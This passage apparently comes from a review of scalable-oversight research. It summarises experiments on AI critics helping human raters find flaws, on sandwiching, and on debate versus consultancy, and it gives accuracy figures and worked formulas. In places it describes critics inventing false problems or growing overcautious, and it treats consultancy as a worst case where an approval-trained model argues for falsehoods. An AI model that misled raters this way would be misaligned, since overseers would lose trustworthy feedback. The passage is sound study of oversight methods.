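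To tell these apart, Saunders and colleagues asked some contractors to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and to record the flaw. Each writer later checked whether other contractors had found it and judged whether those contractors' other critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
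| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The rise from 27% to 45% (each with a standard error of about five points) is the best evidence in the study, because contractors couldn't have produced it by clicking on bad suggestions. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, so contractors didn't accept noticeably worse critiques when they had help. But they reported more critiques overall, so they also reported more invalid ones. Even with help, they missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

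OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) cautions that summarization isn't a hard task, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Critiques could help more on a harder task, where people miss more flaws, or they could help less if people can no longer judge the critiques.

### Bugs in code

OpenAI's next experiment used a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written for its users. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to do this. They tested it on two sets of code, one with bugs that contractors had inserted and one with ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a rater had already noticed during ordinary training work.

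The inserted bugs were also the main source of training data:

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this rule.
2. The contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug.
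3. OpenAI used the rankings to train the critic by RLHF, applied here to critiques instead of answers.

Inserting bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because the contractor knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

For comparison, McAleese and colleagues had contractors write their own reviews. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper plots the catch rates without giving exact figures. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap to the contractors' shorter reviews, their limited knowledge of particular libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs, in that order. They claim only that the contractors represent the people OpenAI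 used to train ChatGPT, not the best human reviewers.

Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique also preferred the model's. They chose model critiques over human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and CriticGPT's over human ones 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes. These are approval rates, so a well-written critique may win even when it is wrong.

### Thoroughness and invented problems

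In one published example, a user asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT identified this security hole, but it also criticized the function for being unable to write to files, although the user had not asked for that.

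McAleese and colleagues found that critics reporting more problems caught more bugs but also made more false or trivial complaints. A critique with more comments has more chances to include a false one. If one comment in ten is false, and the comments are independent, a critique with one comment has a 10% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with four has a 34% chance.

They controlled this balance with a search procedure. It generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code by repeatedly forcing the model to quote another passage and comment on it. It then picked the critique with the highest reward-model score after adding a bonus for each passage quoted. A larger bonus leads to longer critiques, which catch more flaws but also invent more.

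The contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, starting from its critique and changing it as they saw fit. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The results depend on what one compares the teams with:

- Compared with people alone, the teams wrote more thorough critiques but invented more problems.
- Compared with CriticGPT alone, the teams invented fewer problems but were no more thorough.

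The people on the teams therefore helped mainly by filtering out bad complaints. At a given level of thoroughness, the teams made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the search. This advantage didn't show up in contractors' overall preferences, though. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, they preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

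Nobody knows which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would require collecting ratings and training a model at each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, measured the effects of both kinds of mistake in an experiment without people. One small model answered a mathematics problem, a second model criticised the answer, and the first model revised it. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could count how often a critique led the first model to correct a wrong answer and how often it led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

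They found that a critic could easily become too cautious or too aggressive in training. When they rewarded the critic for correct revised answers, it mostly encouraged the first model to leave its answers alone, and few wrong answers got fixed. They then gave a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. The critic then helped fix more wrong answers but did little to prevent right ones from becoming wrong.

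To solve this, Xi and colleagues trained the critic in two stages, first only to judge whether the answer was right and then also to help improve it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, the larger of their two main models.

| Correct final answers | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Critic trained by imitation | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| Critic trained in two stages | 58.4% | 65.7% |
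| Two-stage critic, told whether each answer is right | 63.1% | 78.3% |

MATH and AQuA are sets of mathematics problems. On AQuA, the critic trained by imitation made the final answers worse than having no critic. The bottom row shows how much the better critic still lost through wrong verdicts, nearly 13 points on AQuA. The losses could be smaller with a human rater in between, who might reject some bad critiques that the answering model follows.

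### Do more flaws found mean better ratings?

Raters who find more flaws will reject more wrong outputs, but they may also reject more correct ones. In the notation of the first section, with $c$ for the correctness rate, the share of outputs that raters judge correctly is

$$c \cdot s + (1-c)(1-m).$$

Suppose that help lowers the missed-error rate $m$ by $\Delta m$ and also lowers $s$, the share of correct outputs accepted, by $\Delta s$. Accuracy improves only if

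$$(1-c)\,\Delta m > c\,\Delta s.$$

In an invented example, critiques cut the share of errors that raters miss from 50% to 30%, but also cut the share of correct outputs they accept from 95% to 88%. If 60% of outputs are correct, the raters' accuracy rises from 77% to 81%. If 80% are correct, it falls from 86% to 84%. The critic is equally good at finding flaws in both cases, but a better model produces more correct outputs that raters can wrongly reject. With these numbers, critiques stop improving accuracy once about 74% of outputs are correct.

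Even when 80% of outputs are correct, the help in this example reduces the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from about 12% to 8%. That reduction may be worth the false alarms in a filter, though less so in training.

The main CriticGPT results come from two test sets in which every piece of code contained a known bug. They show how well critics find bugs in faulty code, but not how often a critique would lead a rater to reject code that works.

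Saunders and colleagues' ratings have a related problem. With help, contractors criticised 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Help clearly made them stricter, but without gold labels for the summaries, we can't tell how much of the extra strictness was justified.

The researchers tried to measure accuracy by asking contractors to compare answers, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the gold label. Critiques written by people improved accuracy. Critiques written by the model made the comparisons faster, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be noise. A clear result would have needed much more labelling, so the researchers switched to counting flaws. The study therefore doesn't establish that the model's critiques make overall ratings more accurate, but it doesn't rule this out either, particularly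 since five unassisted people may all miss a flaw that a critique correctly points out.

McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test with a much better gold label. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, where one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly change the contractors' accuracy.

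This result is some evidence against the optimistic reading of the bug-finding results. The researchers had to sample many solutions to find pairs hard enough to challenge the contractors, and they gave the critic just one attempt at each solution. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. A critic with more computing power might have helped, and today's models are much stronger at programming. Still, this was the study's most direct test of whether critiques lead to correct verdicts, and the critiques didn't help much.

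A third experiment looks more favourable. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of them.

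The difference between 24% and 6% partly reflects which answers people reviewed. The first figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and these may well have been worse than average. The comparison is useful for deciding where to send human reviewers, but it doesn't show how much the critique helped someone judge a given answer. The experiment had no gold labels either, so some of the lowered ratings could be mistakes.

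### Recognising a flaw and naming it

Saunders and colleagues had a neat way of measuring the gap between the flaws their model could recognise and those it could explain.

The model wrote two summaries, and the experiment compared two methods of choosing between them. The first method used the model's scores for how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and selected the summary with the better score. The second method had the model write a critique of each summary and a person judge how serious the criticism was, and selected the summary with the less serious flaw. If the first method selected better summaries than the second, the model had some information about quality that its critiques did not convey.

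The scores picked better summaries than the critiques did, and they also did better on a type of logic puzzle. The critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. A person checked each critique, or a program did on the artificial tasks, but nothing checked the scores. This may explain why the critiques sometimes did better.

When a model predicts a flaw that its critique doesn't mention, it may not have identified a specific flaw, because it could be relying on other cues. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a contractor's writing style and predict a flaw because that contractor often makes mistakes.

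McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, also trained separate models to classify code as tampered with or not. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can evidently bring out knowledge that a yes-or-no classifier misses, so the classifier's score isn't an upper limit on what a critic can find.

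Researchers can check whether a critique names the right flaw only if someone has written down what the flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law, the constructed language Lojban and other fields that need expertise. Each contains long solutions or arguments in which experts have checked the reasoning and, for most of the material, located or described the errors. Recchia and colleagues tested whether models released up to mid-2025 could tell if a solution was flawed and whether they could name the flaw.

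The table shows the best model's score on each task. The first column gives an F1 score, which here combines the share of correct solutions a model accepts with the share of its accepted solutions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the flaw | Naming the flaw, comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
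| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (model shown the correct solution) |
| University mathematics and science | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (model shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (programmers) |

On the science questions, GPT-4o told correct solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at explaining the flaws. A helper chosen only for how well it judges whether solutions are correct might therefore write poor critiques.

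The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in only 40% of these arguments, and the human experts in 26%. In most experiments, a rater who rejects faulty code because of an invented bug gets full credit, since the verdict is right. Such raters may do badly on new problems, where the code they reject for an invented reason may not be faulty.

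These scores call for some caution because a Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, and low agreement among experts on some tasks suggests that a flaw doesn't always have one correct description. More importantly for AI-assisted feedback, *FindTheFlaws* tested models and unassisted experts but not people with AI help. Its results indicate how well a model might find flaws, but not what a rater would do with the model's findings.

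### Planted and natural errors

A catch rate is much easier to calculate for planted errors, because their locations are known. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a specific bug than about whether it was thorough or contained false complaints. When there was no known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better.

Good results on inserted errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without the search procedure had learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted ones. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, though it also made fewer false complaints. Adding the search procedure restored much of the thoroughness.

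But the natural errors in that study weren't typical either. A rater had already caught them, so they are a poor sample of the mistakes that raters miss. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find, and contractors had made them subtle on purpose. But they weren't errors that remained after training a model for approval, and a critic might do well on both sets and still miss errors of that kind.

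The *FindTheFlaws* datasets include several compromises between planted and natural errors. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain how they made them. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions, and experts tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. For the programming problems, GPT-4 inserted bugs, and the researchers kept only those it then failed to detect. The medical errors are GPT-4's own mistakes, mostly from questions it had answered incorrectly.

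The medical dataset also shows why researchers so often plant errors. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up, yet for 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues left these questions out of their results because they couldn't be sure of the right answer. Excluding them was sensible, but it removed many of the hardest cases to judge, where raters would most need help.

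Finding a sample of the errors that survive assisted feedback would require training a model on assisted ratings and examining its remaining mistakes, which none of these studies did. Saunders and colleagues left such training to future work, and Xi and colleagues trained the critic but kept the answering model fixed. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test of a critic would compare code from models trained with and without its help, but this was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also give a reason to doubt this assumption. Critics may introduce consistent biases of their own, which collecting more ratings wouldn't average out.

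## Experiments in which people question an AI model or judge a debate

A rater who finds more flaws can still reach the wrong verdict, so other experiments measure how often people's verdicts are correct. Participants question an AI model or read a debate, then answer a question, and researchers who know the correct answer count how many participants get it right. Most flaw-finding studies don't measure this accuracy, although their tasks are more like rating a chatbot's output.

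### Sandwiching

Researchers can score an experiment on supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors only if someone else knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who supply the correct answers only at the end. Researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or medical books.

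In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler version at Anthropic. Participants could question a chat assistant however they liked before choosing one of four answers. They could not retrain the model, and the researchers took gold labels from existing test sets.

One task used MMLU, exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology, and the other used QuALITY, questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, not enough to read the story, while the assistant had the full text. One question was about what a space-patrol captain lost by spending a night in the "Jovian Chamber", and the four answers were different combinations of a missed call-out, a mugging, a lost girlfriend and an addiction.

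| Correct answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did much better than either they or the model did alone, which is complementarity as the first section defined it. The assistant was wrong about a third of the time even at its best. Participants reported that they learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic. Some asked about each answer separately as a true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between so that the assistant couldn't repeat itself. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

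The experiment was small, with five people per task answering 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, so the exclusions make sense, but they also remove the people least likely to improve with help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no one supervising a model on unsolved problems could do. Seeing the answers probably didn't matter much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

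### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People could have achieved these scores even if they were bad at judging the model's answers, by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the others. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that this may explain some of the gain on MMLU.

A rough calculation shows how far such a strategy could go. Let $k$ be the share of questions a person knows, and suppose that the person guesses among four answers on the rest. Unaided accuracy is then

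$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Suppose people know the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. They would score $k + (1-k)/4$, which equals the 57.2% that people scored on MMLU if $k$ is about 43%. If they instead copy a model with accuracy $p$ whenever they don't know, they score $k + (1-k)\,p$. The model scored 57.2% when asked directly, so this comes to 75.6%, very close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed.

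The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can always tell whether they know an answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the observed score, although using the model's best automatic score would close that gap. Still, the calculation shows that people could gain this much without any skill at catching a model's mistakes.

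Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A second set of data from Bowman's team showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the assistant were the main source of the gain, one might expect longer conversations to go better. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because people also ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong however useful the conversation is. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. Participants there could check quotations against the story, so they may well have been doing something closer to real verification.

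The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Its advantage over the model alone is $k(1-p)$, the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With $k$ at 43%, that is 18 points for a model with 57% accuracy but only about 2 points for one with 95%. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows. Models have improved a lot since 2022, so the result on MMLU is weak evidence about whether ordinary people could add anything to a current model's answers to exam questions.

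### When people have little knowledge to fall back on

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which this strategy shouldn't work. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a language very few people know. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with an OpenAI model. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always, and they received the questioning tips that came out of Bowman's experiment.

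Help raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but copying the model's direct answers would have given 75%.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model originally answered wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. To reach 71% overall, participants must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. Compared with copying the model every time, departing from its answers therefore gained participants about 9 points of accuracy on the questions it got wrong and lost them about 13 on the rest.

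Oversight had little to do with 20 of those 72 successes, because the model gave the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from different replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or that hides its errors competently.

Half of the participants also saw two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before their conversation. In the planned analyses, these participants scored 73% overall and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later, exploratory analysis, seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong, which is where raters most need help. There was no sign of a comparable loss on the other questions, but the finding needs a study designed to test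 it.

#### Online research and confirmation bias

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also saw a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

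Freelancers scored 73% with the list of suggested questions and 74% without it, so the list didn't help. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert to something useful, so the list may have failed because these particular suggestions were poor.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms these may trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is elsewhere in the answer. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent the effect.

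Participants' research had some value, because their confidence grew more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong. The study also doesn't isolate confirmation bias. If a wrong answer is plausible enough to fool GPT-4, a quick online search might seem to support it even to an open-minded person. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show different groups opposite answers to the same question and see whether each group's research supported the answer it had seen.

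Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 to 6 in the assisted groups. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 assisted people. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI answer lowered anyone's score. But if people mostly follow the same AI, their scores should cluster around the AI's score, and the assisted scores did cluster around 75%.

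These results fit a broader pattern that Recchia and colleagues cite from a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. When the AI was better than the people at a task, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the two together usually did better than either alone.

### Debate and consultancy

Participants in these studies mostly heard one side, whereas the judge of a debate hears a case for each answer. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two early debate experiments with people who had limited time to consult a QuALITY story. Neither one nor two exchanges of arguments helped them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as finding that short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate.

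In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates and a larger gap in information between debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, but the only parts the judges saw were short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, which software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Most participants were university students with experience of competitive debating.

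Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who has to argue for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge isn't told when. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The questions were about fictional stories the judges hadn't read, so the judges began at close to 50%. The researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared.

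Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the hidden-story design with stronger models. Each of their most persuasive debaters wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The QuALITY paper reports that people who could read the stories got 89% on the dataset's hard questions, only slightly more than the debate judges. But Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound for their own questions, because they kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

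Newer experiments use judges who already have beliefs about the topic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The advantage of debate over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views but could have been due to chance for sceptics, who also improved after consultancy.

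Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five conditions and asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the experiment used no hidden text.

| Human judges | What debaters had and judges lacked | Before help or without it | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
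| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Source articles | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Greater general ability | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Accuracy is nine or ten points higher with debate than with consultancy in every row, even though the tasks are very different. But accuracy is much lower when debaters can't settle the question by quoting a text that the judge hasn't seen.

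The last row also needs careful interpretation because the judges in the debate condition started below chance, at 41%. Carro and colleagues had deliberately recruited about half of their participants because they held a false belief about the topic. A debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%, so only the remaining eight points of the gain are clear evidence that people learned something from the debate. In a larger pool, which adds people who judged a debate before discussing it in a group, judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. This makes it more likely that the debates were informative, though the effect is modest.

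Raters also tend to work in groups. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the group was right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

A judge who always believes the consultant will be right exactly half the time, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer in half the cases. Deference is therefore useless in this design, whereas in ordinary use a model picks its own answer and is usually right more than half the time.

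The effect is visible in the results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for correct and incorrect consultants. When their sessions are pooled, judges ended with the right answer in 84% of cases when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant's answer is treated as an output to be rated, judges accepted 84% of correct outputs and 63% of wrong ones, which is a very high missed-error rate. Half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds after a consultant argued against it.

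With equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, these figures give the 60% in the table. Suppose instead that the consultant had chosen its own side and been right three times in four. If judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been

$$0.75 \times 84\% + 0.25 \times 37\% \approx 72\%,$$

slightly higher than the 70% for debate. Believing the consultant every time would have given 75%. On this calculation, the advantage of debate disappears once the consultant is right about 70% of the time.

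The calculation is rough, because judges might trust a consultant more if it were usually right, and a model defending its own mistake may argue differently from one told to defend an error. But the calculation shows how much a ten-point advantage can depend on assigning the consultant's side by coin toss.

Michael and colleagues had a good reason for the coin toss, because they meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which training for approval has produced a model that will argue for falsehoods as readily as for truths. A judge can't rely on such a model's track record and has to tell good arguments from bad ones, and accuracy with an even split measures that ability. The comparison is therefore informative about deceptive models, but much less so about whether debate would improve the ratings that companies collect on the answers of mostly accurate ones.

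*Open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers, is the better baseline for that. Kenton and colleagues included it in a large set of experiments in 2024, with weaker language models as judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, a debate on the model's preferred answer had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the model's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any other oversight method than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

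In Carro's experiment, people who had read a debate picked the right statement 58% of the time. Five commercial models, all chosen as weaker than the debaters, picked it between 85% and 93% of the time before reading any debate. Asking one of these weaker models would therefore have been far more accurate than asking a person to judge the stronger model's arguments. The participants were members of the public who read three short exchanges. Experts would presumably do better, with or without the debate.

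Debate didn't reliably help those models either. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. A company that replaces human raters with a model can't assume that giving the model a debate to read will improve its ratings.

### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

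Training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing, so debate would be especially attractive if it helped right answers even more.

The notation of the first section helps here. In consultancy, let $s$ be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes and $m$ the share of wrong ones. With an even split,

$$\text{approval} = \frac{s+m}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{s+(1-m)}{2}.$$

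A more persuasive consultant raises approval, but accuracy rises only if $s$, the share of consultants who are right that judges believe, increases by more than $m$, the share who are wrong that judges believe. In a hypothetical example where consultants are right half the time, optimisation raises $s$ from 85% to 92% and $m$ from 45% to 65%. Approval rises from 65% to 78.5%, while accuracy falls from 70% to 63.5%. Consultants who are right may have less room to improve because judges already believe most of them.

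Khan and colleagues found that in consultancy, selecting arguments more heavily for persuasiveness helped wrong consultants more than right ones, and judges became less accurate. In debate, the same kind of selection made judges more accurate. Debaters got better at defending either answer, but they improved more when they had the correct one. The selection used only a model's guess at what would persuade a judge, without access to the story or labels showing the correct answer.

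This is probably the most encouraging result for debate, since it shows that optimising for approval can improve accuracy under the right rules. But Khan and colleagues measured these trends with language models as judges, and the evidence for human judges is thinner. Michael and colleagues found that judges did better in debate, and worse in consultancy, when the speakers were skilled humans rather than GPT-4. That agrees with the trend, but it compares only two kinds of speaker, who differ in much more than persuasiveness.

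In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the models improved through training instead of selection. Again, better debaters led to more accurate judgements, even though the training didn't reward accuracy. Better consultants made no apparent difference to accuracy, which is less alarming than the decline Khan and colleagues saw.

In the same study, most of the benefit of debate came from hearing both sides, although the theoretical case for debate relies on an opponent exposing false claims. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither side sees the other's arguments. Accuracy was about 77%, close to that of debate, compared with 68% for a single consultant. The judge therefore gained little or nothing from the debaters' refutations. Either the models weren't refuting each other properly or the judge couldn't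 use the refutations.

If judges benefit mainly from comparing two cases, the help is simpler to provide, because a company could show raters two independent arguments without running a debate. But the trend with persuasiveness is also less reassuring, because these judges may have no protection when the false case is better argued.

### From two answers to open-ended outputs

Almost all of these experiments ask people to choose between two answers, exactly one of which is correct, so one debater always has a correct answer to defend. A judge can also choose correctly by noticing that one answer is bad, without understanding why the other is good. When a rater compares two outputs from a real model, both may be wrong, and the better debater may be defending the less obvious error.

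A long answer also contains many claims. If a judge settled each of ten claims separately with 88% accuracy, and the errors were independent, the judge would get all ten right only 28% of the time. A critic could pick the most doubtful claim and debate only that one, but then the result would depend on the critic choosing the right claim, which an experiment with two fixed answers doesn't test.

Judges who couldn't see the story lacked information, but they could understand it once they had it. A single verified quotation from a science-fiction story can settle what happened to a character. In a difficult proof, a rater may have every line and still be unable to see which one is wrong, and showing them that line again doesn't help much. Barnes and Christiano worried about errors like this in long technical arguments, and such errors have little chance to arise in short debates about stories.

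Carro and colleagues' review of the field supports this distinction. Debate has helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues it didn't consistently beat answering directly when judges and debaters had the same information. Debate also helped Carro's human judges without a hidden text, but the gains were smaller, which suggests that 84% or 88% is too optimistic a forecast for most rating work.

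The results from experiments with a hidden story probably apply best to AI agents like the coding agent described earlier, whose raters see only a report and part of a log. If a debater quoted a command from the full record, the rater would understand it, and software could confirm it was genuine. This setup is quite close to what Michael and Khan tested, provided the debaters can see the record and the judge can trust the quotations.

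Real raters also usually see the model's output from the start, whereas the judge in most debate experiments sees two answers and doesn't know which one the debating model would have given. Recchia and colleagues worry that seeing the output is enough to bias raters towards accepting it before any debate begins, particularly if the model has a good reputation. Their freelancers had the same problem when they began their research with GPT-4's answer already in mind.

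*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a setup closer to the rating task. The judge sees a problem, one proposed answer rather than a prepared pair, and a critic's position or argument, then decides whether to approve the answer. The verdict is used as a reward for the model that wrote the answer. Such an experiment can report separately how many correct answers and how many wrong answers the judge accepts.

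## Experiments that vary the help given to raters

A company that gives its raters an AI helper has to decide how much of the helper's work they see and which items to send them at all. Three recent studies tried different options and scored the results against gold labels. (Rishub Jain worked on all three, so they share some methods and aren't fully independent.)

Earlier results, including Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, were discouraging. But Jain and colleagues report that the review also found complementarity is more likely when the AI completes parts of the task instead of the whole.

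In 2023 Si, Goyal and colleagues studied fact-checking in a paper whose title gives its main result, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. According to Jain and colleagues, people in that study did not over-rely on the AI when they saw retrieved passages. Explanations for both sides also reduced over-reliance, but made people reject more of the AI's correct answers.

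### Sending people only the items the AI is unsure about

Jain's team took 1,918 sentences from real conversations with Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. In one typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, the chatbot wrote that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

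The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained on fact-checks written by people. It checked each sentence 50 times, and a program discarded the badly formatted attempts, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of attempts with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 attempts ended with the verdict "Accurate", the confidence was 61%.

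The AI was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for individual people without help and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.) People did better than the AI only where its confidence was low, so the researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote otherwise.

The benefit of this kind of routing is easy to calculate. Let $f$ be the share of items that go to people, $h$ the people's accuracy on those items, and $p$ the AI's accuracy on the same items. The accuracy of the whole system then changes by

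$$f\,(h-p).$$

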